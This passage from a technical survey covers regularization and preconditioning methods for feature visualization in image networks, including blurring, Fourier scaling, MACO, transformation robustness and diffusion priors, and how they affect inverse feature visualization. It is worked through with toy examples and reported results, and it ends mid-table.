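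For an image 224 pixels wide and a blur of one pixel, the fraction b of a wave's amplitude that remains after each blur is 0.9996 at 1 cycle and 0.20 at 64 cycles. If the gradient adds a constant amount to each wave at every step, the wave grows until the blur removes as much per step as the gradient adds. Its amplitude is then b/(1 − b) times the size of one gradient step. The 1-cycle wave can reach about 2,500 times the size of a step, but the 64-cycle wave can't exceed a quarter of a step, however long the ascent runs.

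Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other operations: shrinking all pixel values slightly, setting pixels with small values to zero, and setting pixels that contribute little to the activation to zero. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that complemented each other. Three of the four used a blur with a width of 0.5 or 1 pixel, applied only every fourth step because blurring takes more time than the other operations. The combination they considered best used the one-pixel blur and almost nothing else. The only combination without a blur produced images with high-frequency patterns.

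Frequency penalties can't distinguish an edge from noise. Suppose that a network responds best when every wave has strength 1, and that its activation falls by ½(c − 1)² for a wave of strength c. With the penalty ½ · 0.01 · n²c², the best strength becomes 1/(1 + 0.01n²):

| Cycles across the image | Strength at the new optimum | Remaining gradient of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
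| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If the 64-cycle wave was part of a real edge, the edge is now blurred. The remaining gradient is also a problem for Grad-IFV, because the activation's gradient at 64 cycles is almost as large as it was at a blank image, even though the image is exactly optimal for the penalized objective.

A *bilateral filter* smooths the image with less damage to edges. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted by how close they are and how similar their values are:

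I_p ← Σ G(distance from p to q) · H(I_p − I_q) · I_q / (sum of the weights)

G and H are bell-shaped functions. Averaging each pixel with its immediate neighbors turns the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1, which blurs the edge. If H has a width of 0.1, pixels on opposite sides of the edge barely influence each other, so the edge stays sharp, while a ripple of ±0.02 still disappears. Mike Tyka used this filter for class visualizations in 2016, and Olah and colleagues consider it a slight improvement over blurring. It works only if the noise is fainter than the edges, so it would leave a full-contrast checkerboard almost unchanged.

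### Blurring the gradient

In 2015, Audun Øygard blurred the gradient instead of the image. This slows the growth of fine patterns, but they keep growing as long as the gradient keeps adding to them. In the example with the steady gradient, blurring the image limited the 64-cycle wave to a quarter of one step. Blurring the gradient lets the wave grow by a fifth of a step every time, so after 1,000 steps it has grown as much as it would in 200 steps without blurring.

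This is an example of *preconditioning*. To see what it does, describe the image by new variables z, with I = Az for some invertible matrix A. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇a, so one step of ascent is

z ← z + ηAᵀ∇a

Multiplying both sides by A shows what happens to the image:

I ← I + ηAAᵀ∇a

Changing the variables therefore has the same effect as multiplying the gradient by AAᵀ. The stationary points stay the same because A is invertible, as in the earlier switch from pixels to waves. A small step still increases the activation, by about η∇aᵀAAᵀ∇a = η‖Aᵀ∇a‖², which is positive wherever the gradient isn't zero.

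When AAᵀ is a Gaussian blur of width s, A is a blur of width s/√2. Blurring the gradient is therefore the same as ordinary gradient ascent on a sharper hidden image z, whose slightly blurred version, Az, is the visualization.

The argument requires A to be invertible, and the FORGrad filter from the previous section is not, because it deletes all frequencies above a cut-off. The ascent then stops as soon as the low-frequency part of the gradient is zero, even if the high-frequency part is large, so a hard cut-off is a constraint on the optimization.

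*Laplacian-pyramid normalization*, which Alexander Mordvintsev applied to DeepDream in 2016, splits the gradient into bands, from coarse to fine, and rescales each band to a similar strength before adding them back together. Olah and colleagues describe this as an adaptive step size in the same space as gradient blurring. The rescaled gradient does not shrink near a peak, which is a drawback for inversion because, with a fixed step size, the image keeps moving around the peak instead of settling on it.

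### Scaled Fourier coefficients and colours

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimize the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels, and scale them so that low frequencies change more easily. If the scale is 1/n for frequency n, a variable z_n produces a wave of strength z_n/n. The factor 1/n applies twice, once when the chain rule computes the gradient for z_n and once when the change in z_n changes the image. A gradient component g_n therefore becomes a step of g_n/n².

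For example, a gradient might have components of 1 at 1 cycle and 4 at 64 cycles. Plain ascent would make the fine wave grow four times as fast as the coarse one. With the scaling, the steps are 1 and 4/64², or about 0.001.

This scale gives the variables z_n about equal energy in photographs, where waves get weaker roughly in proportion to 1/n. Olah and colleagues suggest choosing variables that are uncorrelated and equally strong in natural images. Pixels are a poor choice because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The Fourier transform removes such correlations if they are the same everywhere in the image.

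Variables of this kind have AAᵀ = C, where C is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. The image therefore moves by ηC∇a at each step. The two-class classifier in the previous section shows why this helps. Its two directions had variances of 1 and 0.0025, and its gradient, (1, 20), looked like noise because it lay almost entirely along the direction in which the images hardly vary. Multiplying the gradient by the variances gives (1, 0.05), which is exactly the mean of the class.

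This won't hold exactly in a deep network, which isn't a linear classifier, but something similar may happen there. Yosinski and colleagues found that the five lowest-frequency edge filters in a network's first layer had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones. They suspect that later layers compensate by giving the high-frequency filters larger weights, much as the classifier in the example does.

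Colours need separate treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measure these correlations in the training images and use a *Cholesky decomposition*, which writes the 3 × 3 covariance matrix of the colours as LLᵀ, with L a triangular matrix. L then plays the role of A. With only two colours of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9,

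L = [1, 0; 0.9, 0.436]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both colours, becomes a step of (1.9, 1.9). A gradient of (1, −1), which raises one colour and lowers the other, becomes (0.1, −0.1). The ascent can still produce garish colours, but it takes 19 times as long.

### An unscaled Fourier transform changes nothing

Without the scaling, A is the inverse Fourier transform. With the usual normalization, this transform is orthogonal, so AAᵀ is the identity matrix and plain gradient ascent takes exactly the same steps as it would with pixels. A different normalization only changes the step size by a constant factor.

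Papers sometimes credit the Fourier transform itself with reducing the noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write that the Fourier form "inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts". Their printed algorithm starts from random Fourier coefficients and runs 1,000 steps of plain gradient ascent without scaling by frequency, so the transform can't reduce noise there. The random shift, scaling or rotation applied at each step is a likelier explanation for any improvement, unless their code includes frequency scaling or an adaptive optimizer that the printed algorithm omits.

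The choice of variables does matter with an adaptive optimizer. Adam divides each variable's gradient by an estimate of its usual size, so all variables move by similar amounts. In the first step, they all move by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign. The pixel gradient (4, −2, 4, −2) from the previous section consisted of a smooth part of strength 1 and a checkerboard of strength 3. If Adam optimizes the pixels, its first step is proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1), a pure checkerboard. If it optimizes the waves instead, both parts get equal strength, and the step is proportional to (2, 0, 2, 0).

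The steps for the two waves with gradients of 1 and 4 are as follows, relative to the step at 1 cycle:

| Variables and optimizer | Step at 1 cycle | Step at 64 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, plain ascent | 1 | 4 |
| Unscaled waves, plain ascent | 1 | 4 |
| Unscaled waves, Adam (first step) | 1 | 1 |
| Waves scaled by 1/n, Adam (first step) | 1 | 0.016 |
| Waves scaled by 1/n, plain ascent | 1 | 0.001 |

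Adam cancels the factor 1/n from the chain rule, so 1/n applies only once, through the scaling. Most of the smoothness comes from this scaling, because Adam alone takes equal steps in all waves, and the result still looks like noise. Olah and colleagues used scaling and Adam together, with decorrelated colours and random transformations, and ran 2,560 steps for each image.

### Does a preconditioner only speed up the search?

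Olah and colleagues left open whether preconditioning only reaches the same image sooner or leads to a different one. Plain gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was just slow. But with all other regularization turned off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

If there is only one peak, a preconditioner can only change how fast ascent reaches it. In the earlier example of the faint checkerboard, −½(100a² + b²), dividing the gradient for a by 100 makes the peak equally steep in both directions. Ascent then reaches the peak in a single step of size 1, whereas plain ascent took hundreds of steps.

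Even then, the images can look different until the ascent finishes. Suppose a plain step covers 10% of the remaining distance to the peak for every wave. With the 1/n scaling and plain ascent, the 1-cycle wave covers 99% of its distance in 44 steps. The 64-cycle wave has covered only 6% after 2,560 steps and would need about 190,000 to reach 99%. Such an image looks clean because the ascent stopped early. Grad-IFV would detect a large gradient in it, as in a penalized image.

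With several peaks, a preconditioner can change where the ascent ends. Take a feature that responds to a coarse pattern of strength l and a fine pattern of strength h:

a = ½l² + 2h² − ¼l⁴ − h⁴ − 3l²h²

The objective has a peak of height 0.25 at l = 1, h = 0, where only the coarse pattern is present, and a peak of height 1 at l = 0, h = 1, where only the fine pattern is present. Its last term makes the two patterns compete. In plain ascent with small steps from l = h = 0.1, the fine pattern grows about four times as fast as the coarse one and suppresses it. If the preconditioner divides the gradient for h by 64², the coarse pattern grows first and the fine one dies out. The preconditioned ascent therefore ends at the lower peak, with a pattern that a person can see, even though the objective, the starting point and the stationary points are the same.

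Both explanations are possible, and experiments on real networks are needed to decide between them. Reinbold and Westermann's comparison of pixels, waves and scaled waves suggests that selection plays a part. The images looked different, yet Grad-IFV worked equally well on all of them, so they were probably all close to stationary points. But different random starts also lead to different images. A proper test would compare the methods from the same start and run each until its gradient is negligible.

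### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that scaling stops working well on newer networks. They used scaled Fourier coefficients to generate ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, then averaged the strength of each frequency across the images. The images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. One would expect scaling to allow such an excess, because it slows the growth of fine patterns without limiting how strong they become.

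Their own method, MACO, sets a limit. A Fourier coefficient can be written as

r e^{iφ}

where the magnitude r is the strength of a wave and the phase φ is its offset. MACO fixes every r at the average over a set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and runs gradient ascent only on the phases, which start at random. This halves the number of variables and needs no penalty weight.

Phases determine where waves line up. The waves sin t, ⅓ sin 3t and ⅕ sin 5t add up to nearly a sharp edge at t = 0. Shifting them by random amounts destroys the edge without changing their strengths. MACO can therefore produce sharp edges, which a frequency penalty discourages. Fel and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase.

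However, MACO can't produce an image with an unusual mix of frequencies, such as the one that most activates the checkerboard detector from the first section, which has all its energy in a single wave. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some things about a network, including spurious features.

The constraint also affects inversion. For each wave, MACO can move only around a circle of radius r, so it stops when the gradient points straight towards or away from the centre. The gradient with respect to the phases is then zero, but the gradient with respect to the pixels usually isn't. Grad-IFV would therefore have to use derivatives with respect to the phases. These derivatives are still linear in the target, apart from the factor that Grad-IFV drops, so the singular value method would still apply.

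### How much does MACO improve the images?

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with scaled Fourier coefficients and with ordinary pixels on an improved ResNet and two vision transformers, using 500 class visualizations per network. One of the transformers, FlexiViT, accepts image patches of different sizes. Their plausibility score is the distance between a visualization and real images of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the whole set of visualizations with a set of photographs. Lower is better for both scores.

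| Score and method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| Plausibility, scaled Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Plausibility, pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID, MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| FID, scaled Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| FID, pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |

Scaling the Fourier coefficients improved plausibility by only 3% to 5% over pixels, and FID on FlexiViT was slightly worse. MACO was clearly better on plausibility, but its FID on the ResNet was hardly better than with scaled coefficients. Six other classifiers also recognized the MACO images more often, with accuracies of 48% to 97%, compared with 20% to 64% for the scaled coefficients.

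These scores are somewhat biased toward MACO, because they improve with similarity to ImageNet photographs and MACO takes its magnitudes from them. Fel and colleagues excluded methods with learned image priors from the comparison for a similar reason.

The methods also differed in their random transformations: MACO used noise and random crops, while the other two used a set of ten transformations. An ablation on FlexiViT measured the effect of these transformations, with scores on a different scale from those in the table. With their transformations, MACO scored 572 on plausibility and 211 on FID, and scaled Fourier coefficients scored 673 and 259. Without any transformations (and without MACO's transparency mask), MACO scored 707 and 325, and scaled Fourier coefficients scored 736 and 313. The magnitude constraint alone was thus slightly better on plausibility and slightly worse on FID,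 and most of MACO's advantage appeared only in combination with the crops and noise.

In the ablation, the mask and the transformations also lowered activation. The class score was 5.1 for the full version of MACO and 11.7 without them, so the most natural-looking images did not activate the class most.

Fel and colleagues then tested whether the images help people predict what a network responds to. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the copy that would activate a class more strongly. One group saw scaled Fourier visualizations of the class, a second saw MACO visualizations with the transparency mask, a third saw MACO visualizations without it, and a control group saw none. The mask fades out regions that had small gradients during the ascent. Each participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes in each of three networks.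 Fel and colleagues excluded 17 of the 191 participants for performing significantly below chance.

MACO raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.69 with the mask and 0.92 without it, compared with the control group. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 67% of the time with the mask and 72% without it. The gains in log-odds over scaled Fourier visualizations were 0.43 and 0.66, respectively. Scaled Fourier visualizations did not help significantly more than no visualization, and the two MACO groups did not differ significantly from each other. Here, too, the groups saw images made with different transformations, so the study compares whole methods and does not isolate the effect of the magnitude constraint.

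### Recipes in recent papers

The older penalties are still in use. Flovik visualizes features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a ResNet and a vision transformer. He optimizes pixels using random transformations and penalizes both total variation and squared pixel values.

Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo do feature inversion with a total variation weight of 2, random shifts and a Gaussian blur of half a pixel every 50 steps. They start with an image of 28 × 28 pixels and enlarge it in stages to 224 × 224, with 4,000 steps of Adam at each size. Starting small also limits frequency, since an image 28 pixels wide can't hold a wave with more than 14 cycles. The coarse layout has to form first, and later stages can add fine detail.

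Zhu and Cangelosi describe MACO in their review of earlier work but optimize the full Fourier spectrum themselves. The three papers show that no single method has replaced the others, but they are too small a sample to show how common each one is. All three also rely on random transformations.

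## How do random transformations and image priors help, and could the inversion use them?

Frequency penalties and preconditioners treat all fine detail alike. Random transformations suppress patterns that work only at one position, size or angle, and image priors favour images that look like photographs. Reinbold and Westermann hoped to add both to inverse feature visualization. In theory, a prior fits their method fairly easily, but transformations fit exactly only if the cosine term is dropped.

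### Averaging over transformed copies

*Transformation robustness* means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image at random before each step of gradient ascent. If τ is a random transformation, the ascent maximizes

F(I) = E[a(τ(I))]

where E is the average over all transformations. Each step uses one random τ and so follows a noisy estimate of the gradient of F. The errors largely cancel over many steps.

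Shifts remove the checkerboard that strided layers leave in the gradient. The earlier four-pixel gradient, (4, −2, 4, −2), is tied to the network's grid, so after a one-pixel shift the image receives (−2, 4, −2, 4) instead. The two average to (1, 1, 1, 1). Shifts can't remove a fine pattern that a channel detects at every position, because the channel responds just as strongly after the shift.

Rotation and scaling affect those patterns too. A rotation of 5° moves a pixel that is 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels. This distance is a small fraction of a cycle for a wave as wide as the image, but more than two cycles for a wave that repeats every 4 pixels. Transformed pixels also land between the original positions, so the software has to interpolate, which blurs the finest detail. For example, interpolating after a shift of half a pixel turns the row 0, 1, 0, 1 into uniform grey.

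In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid edge artefacts and shift it by up to 16 pixels. They then scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotate it by up to 5° either way, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop off the padding. They found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a method that reduces high frequencies.

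Averaging over small random changes in brightness also smooths a rapidly changing activation, as in SmoothGrad. Averaging over Gaussian changes with standard deviation σ multiplies a wave sin(ωv) by exp(−σ²ω²/2). In the earlier example of a hill with a ripple, the ripple has ω = 1000, so σ = 0.005 multiplies it by exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004. The hill drops by about 0.0001 and keeps its shape. Gradient ascent from a black pixel now reaches 0.5, whereas before it got stuck almost at once.

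Shifting an image changes a pixel's brightness only as much as the pixel differs from its neighbours, so it doesn't reduce the ripple in a uniform area. Adding random noise to the pixels, as MACO does, reduces the ripple there too.

### Generators and denoisers

A learned prior is a model of what photographs look like. *Feature Visualization* describes two ways to use one, and cites Nguyen and colleagues for both. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016), they search among the outputs of a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into an image. The ascent changes z instead of the pixels:

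z ← z + η DG(z)ᵀ ∇a(G(z))

Here DG is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to z. Multiplying by its transpose discards any part of the gradient that the generator can't reproduce. For example, a generator that can only brighten or darken four pixels together turns the gradient (4, −2, 4, −2) into an equal change for all four.

In *Plug & play generative networks* (2016), Nguyen and colleagues use a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from images. By Tweedie's formula, the denoiser's correction D(I) − I is approximately σ² ∇ log p(I), where p is the density of noisy photographs. One can therefore add it to the ascent:

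I ← I + η [∇a(I) + w (D(I) − I)/σ²]

This performs gradient ascent on a(I) + w log p(I). If a is the log-probability of a class given the image and w = 1, then by Bayes' rule the sum equals the log-density of images of that class, up to a constant. A strong enough feature gradient can still outweigh a denoiser, but it can't produce an image that a generator is unable to output.

### Reweighting the distribution of photographs

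Zhou and colleagues point out that even a simple penalty is a prior. Maximizing s(I) − λR(I), where s is the feature's activation, R is the penalty and λ is its weight, finds the most probable image under a density proportional to exp(s(I) − λR(I)). If R is total variation, a uniform image is the most probable under the prior alone.

They also object to looking for the single most probable image, because it can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose an image's 154,587 pixel values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The most probable image is all zeros, but almost every image drawn this way is noise with a Euclidean norm of about 393.

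Their alternative is to look for a distribution q of images. Its average activation must reach a chosen level, and among all distributions that reach it, q should differ least from the distribution p of natural images. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q. The solution is

q(I) = p(I) exp(βs(I)) / Z

where β increases with the required activation and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A toy case with four kinds of image shows the effect:

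| Kind of image | Activation | Share under p | Share at β = 2.3 | Share at β = 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photographs | 0 | 90% | 32% | below 0.01% |
| Weak examples | 1 | 9% | 32% | about 0.01% |
| Strong examples | 2 | 1% | 36% | 1% |
| Adversarial noise | 5 | one in a billion | below 0.01% | 99% |

Plain maximization would always produce the noise. The formula avoids this at β = 2.3, because the noise is too rare to matter, but when β is large the noise dominates.

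A simpler rule would keep only the natural images whose activation exceeds some threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, the resulting distribution is never closer to p than their own solution. The rule also tends to select images just above the threshold, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

Their method, EnergyDPS, draws images from q using a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small denoising steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished picture, computes the feature's activation on that estimate, and moves the noisy image slightly along the gradient of this activation. It needs no extra training, but is slower than ordinary gradient ascent and uses more memory.

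DiffExplainer and DEXTER, both from 2025, guide a diffusion model by searching for a text prompt that generates images that activate the target. Zhou and colleagues argue that this limits the search to things a prompt can describe, which excludes many internal features.

They compared three methods on 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, after tuning each method to reach a similar activation. QualiCLIP and NRQM score image quality automatically. Four people also rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images.

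| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.92 |

Two AI raters also ranked EnergyDPS first. But a diffusion model makes natural-looking pictures whatever guides it, so the quality scores are weak evidence about the feature. The ratings are better evidence, though they measure whether a set of images has a clear common theme, not whether that theme activates the feature.

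### What came from the prior?

*Feature Visualization* (2017) argued that learned priors give the most photorealistic results but may make it unclear whether part of an image came from the network under study or from the prior.

Suppose a feature responds only to dogs. Dogs appear in 10% of photographs, and grass appears in 80% of the photographs with dogs and 20% of the others. Grass is then in 26% of all photographs. If reweighting raises the share of photographs with dogs to 90%, it raises the share with grass to 74%, although the feature ignores grass. Comparing the result with unguided samples from the prior doesn't reveal that the feature ignores grass, because grass has become more common. Dataset examples have the same weakness. One could test whether the feature responds to grass by removing the grass from an image and measuring the activation again.

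Zhou and colleagues showed that an image's content can change substantially while a feature's activation stays about the same. They guided EnergyDPS with both a feature and a score for how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. As the text score rose from 4 to 41, the subject of the images changed, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They use this result to argue against adding a text objective, but a prior could influence the content in the same way.

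Zhou and colleagues consider the distribution of natural images a suitable prior because people can inspect such images and because the network under study is itself a model of natural images. They concede that this prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Ilyas and colleagues showed, using mislabelled training sets, that networks do use patterns people can't see. A prior is therefore useful for finding recognizable things that activate a feature, but not for finding everything that activates it.

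### Starting from a plausible image

A weaker kind of prior affects only the starting image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, tested it on one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, visualizing both raw channels and features from a sparse autoencoder. Their gradient ascent changes the *latent*, the compressed version of the image that the generator works on.

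To make a starting image, they had the generator draw a picture while they artificially strengthened the feature. Without this starting image, both kinds of visualization collapsed into high-frequency noise for all twelve channels and features they tested. However, they tuned one setting at a time and made this comparison before tuning most of the other regularization, so it doesn't show that the full set of methods would also have failed from a random start. Early layers gave clear images even with a very simple version of the method, which they attribute to there being fewer convolutional blocks between those layers and the input.

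Dividing the gradient's waves by their frequency helped for four of the six raw channels and made no clear difference for one. The remaining channel looked washed out with it. None of the six autoencoder features looked worse. The final settings differed in other ways:

| Setting | Raw channels | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the feature in the starting image | 50 | 500 |
| Total variation penalty | 0.5 | 0 |
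| Blur of the gradient | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty on the latent's mean and spread | 0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty on latent values beyond ±3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both used small shifts (one latent position), rotations (5°) and scaling (a factor of 1.1). Stronger transformations destroyed the structure in most raw channels, but for one autoencoder feature they turned a muddy, crowd-like texture into cables, which also appeared in the dataset examples. Two of the penalties had the same effect on this feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that regularization can help the ascent leave an uninterpretable local maximum.

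The starting image can also supply content. At one setting, a house-like shape appeared for a raw channel, but it also appeared for unrelated channels with the same random seed. One autoencoder feature seemed to show a human figure at two stages of the generation process, but at a third stage the result was a plain image that resembled the starting image.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all of this by eye, without a numerical measure of interpretability. For tuning, they studied only the first 30 channels and 30 features, and continued with those that had the most promising starting images. Their results are a useful recipe for this layer, but they can't show how much each method contributes in general.

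They also stopped after 100 steps, because running for 1,000 or 2,000 steps at the higher learning rates brought high-frequency artefacts back. The clean images are therefore probably not at an optimum, which would make them unsuitable for Grad-IFV.

### Transformations in the inversion

Reinbold and Westermann proposed adding input priors and transformation robustness to make their predictions less sensitive to noise and to a change of network. They didn't work out the mathematics, and nobody else appears to have published it. The new derivations below start from their gradient formula and haven't been tested on real networks.

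Write J for the Jacobian Dy. Without the cosine term (k = 0), the gradient for a target objective x is Jᵀx. If the maker of the image used random transformations, the average gradient should be zero instead:

E[J_τᵀ x] = J̄ᵀx

J_τ is the Jacobian of the transformed image's feature response with respect to the original image, and J̄ is its average over all transformations. The target x is the same for every transformation, so we can take it outside the average. The task is then to minimize ‖J̄ᵀx‖² over unit vectors x, which is the same singular value problem with J̄ in place of J.

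The ripple example shows how averaging could help the inversion. Ascent on the average ends at v ≈ 0.5, where the plain slope of the right feature is −8.8. The smooth feature, −5v², is less steep there, so comparing plain slopes would pick the wrong feature. The averaged slope of the right feature is almost zero, and rounding the saved image changes it by only about 0.02.

The average requires many Jacobians. Reinbold and Westermann needed 0.7 seconds for each GoogLeNet Jacobian, so 100 transformations would take over a minute per image. Olah and colleagues' settings allow more than a million combinations, so a program would have to sample them. With N random transformations, the quantity it minimizes is on average

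‖J̄ᵀx‖² + (1/N) E‖(J_τ − J̄)ᵀx‖²

The extra term favours features whose gradients barely change between transformations, even if the image was not made for them, and it disappears only as N grows.

Smoothing could also worsen Grad-IFV's existing failure on large layers with k = 0, which happens because some accidental combination of gradients nearly cancels. Suppose averaging removed all waves with more than 6 cycles in either direction. That would leave 13 × 13 = 169 independent numbers per colour, or 507 across the three colours. The GoogLeNet layer has 512 features, so some combinations would cancel exactly at every image. Real transformations are less drastic, but they also leave fewer frequencies in which the gradients can differ.

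The cosine term fixed this for Reinbold and Westermann, but it doesn't combine well with transformations. The average gradient becomes

(k+1) E[q_τ^k J_τᵀ Z_τ x]

where q_τ is the cosine between x and the response to the transformed image, and Z_τ is the matrix Z_k for that response. Without transformations, there is only one cosine, and Grad-IFV drops it as a common factor. Now each transformation has its own. With k = 2, a transformation with a cosine of 0.9 has nine times the weight of one with 0.3, and these weights change with x. The expression is cubic in x, so a singular value decomposition can't minimize its length.

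If the cosine hardly varies between transformations, one can still treat it as a common factor, which may be reasonable for an image whose activations stay the same when it moves slightly. An exact solution is to average the feature responses before applying the cosine term, using S(x, E[y(τ(I))]) as the objective. The original method then works for any k, because there is only one response, one cosine and one Jacobian, J̄. But the maker of the image would have to use this objective too, and so process several transformed copies at each step instead of one.

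### Priors in the inversion

With k = 0 and a prior R of weight w, gradient ascent maximizes x·y(I) − wR(I). At the optimum, the feature's gradient equals the prior's, so the inversion should minimize

‖Jᵀx − w∇R(I)‖²

over unit vectors x. Because of the second term, the singular vector with the smallest singular value is no longer the answer. In general, the minimum has the form

x = w (JJᵀ + μ Id)⁻¹ J∇R

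and a search over the single number μ finds the value for which x has length one.

For example, suppose two features have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1) at the finished image, and the prior's gradient is (1.8, 0.8). If the true weight is w = 1, the target must be (0.6, 0.8), since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Assuming a different weight gives a different answer:

| Assumed w | Recovered target | Error |
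|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Grad-IFV) | (0, 1) | 37° |
| 0.5 | (0.32, 0.95) | 18° |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0° |
| 2 | (0.91, 0.41) | 29° |

A known prior determines the sign of the target, which plain Grad-IFV can't do. It also stops a dead neuron from passing the test on its own, because the neuron's zero gradient can't balance the prior's gradient.

If w is unknown, one can minimize over w as well. The best w cancels the part of Jᵀx along ∇R, leaving only the perpendicular part. Minimizing the length of that part is again a singular value problem, and in the example it gives (0.6, 0.8) without knowing w. This also works with the cosine term, because the unknown weight absorbs the factor (k+1)q^k. The method ignores one direction out of the 150,528 in a GoogLeNet image, or one for each penalty if there are several. A feature whose gradient always points along ∇R would therefore count as a match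 for any image. A roughness detector might do this if R is total variation.

The method still requires knowing which prior the maker used. For a denoiser with noise level σ, ∇R is −(D(I) − I)/σ². For a generator, the derivatives must be taken with respect to z, so someone must first find the z that produced the image. If z has 128 entries and there are 512 features, at least 384 independent combinations of features have a zero gradient at every image, so the inversion can't work.

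EnergyDPS needs a different approach because its images are random samples instead of maxima. Reinbold and Westermann define the answer to the inverse problem as the target that makes the image most likely, although Grad-IFV minimizes the gradient instead. For an ideal sample from Zhou and colleagues' distribution, with s = x·y, the part of the log-probability that depends on x is

βx·y(I) − log Z(x)

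Z(x) is the average of exp(βx·y) over natural images, and one could estimate it by running photographs through the network. The estimate uses only activations, so noise in the gradient wouldn't affect it. It would be unreliable for large β, because a few rare photographs would dominate the average.

Even with transformations or priors, the size of a gradient doesn't measure distance from the optimum. For example, averaging the function −|v − 5| over small shifts rounds its peak, but farther away the slope still has magnitude 1 at every distance. The image also still has to be close to an optimum of the modified objective.

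### Feature inversion with a guarantee

Mathematicians have proved more about feature inversion, which recovers an unknown image from its known activations. Wang and Benning (2023) note in *A Lifted Bregman Formulation for the Inversion of Deep Neural Networks* that Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions work in practice but have not been proved stable when the activations contain errors.

Their method treats the output of every layer as a separate unknown and penalizes any mismatch between neighbouring layers. For a ReLU unit with input v and a desired output u ≥ 0, the penalty is

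B = ½u² + ½ max(v, 0)² − uv

The new penalty is zero exactly when u = max(v, 0), where u is the desired output and v is the unit's current input. It also removes the problem of zero gradients in inactive units. Suppose u is 1 but v is −3. The usual squared error has zero slope there because the unit is off, so gradient descent can't correct it. The new penalty has slope max(v, 0) − u = −1, so descent raises v until the unit switches on.

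For a one-layer network, Wang and Benning prove that the reconstruction approaches the true input as the error δ in the activations goes to zero. If several inputs give the same activations, "true input" means the one that the prior R favours most. For ReLU, under further conditions, the error bound is proportional to δ. With R = ½‖I‖², this bound applies to the squared distance between the reconstruction and the true input, so halving the bound on the distance requires reducing δ to a quarter of its value.

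One can invert a deeper network one layer at a time, but the guarantee then requires a bound on the error at each layer, which they call a "rather unrealistic assumption". Solving for all layers together removes this requirement, but *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) still lists a full convergence theory for that problem as an open question.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to inverse feature visualization. It applies to recovering an image from activations measured with error, whereas Grad-IFV starts with the image and is used to find the objective it was optimized for. Even an exact reconstruction from the activations would only return that same image.

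## Does an image made for one network work for another?

An image made for one network usually doesn't work for another. When researchers match an image to the late layers of one network, most other networks can't classify it, and neither can people. Images transfer better when the network they are made for avoids aliasing or was trained on adversarial examples, or when they are optimized for several convolutional networks at once. This evidence is about recognition, but inverse feature visualization needs more than recognition. Grad-IFV can match a feature in network A to one in network B only if the image made for A is also close to an optimum in B. Reinbold and Westermann warned that it may not be, and Reinbold's dissertation reports that their later attempts to match features this way gave unsatisfactory results, even for class scores.

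### Recognition and optimality

An image can work in a second network by every ordinary standard and still mislead Grad-IFV. Suppose an image has only two properties, the strength c of some coarse stripes and the strength h of a faint fine pattern. Networks A and B both have a stripe detector. The two detectors agree about the stripes but prefer slightly different fine patterns:

A: −½(c − 1)² − 50(h − 0.05)²

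B: −½(c − 1)² − 50(h + 0.05)²

Network B also has an unrelated feature, −½(c + 1)² − ½h². Gradient ascent on A's stripe detector produces the image c = 1, h = 0.05. In network B, this image gives the following values:

| Feature of network B | Activation | Distance to its peak | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe detector | −0.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
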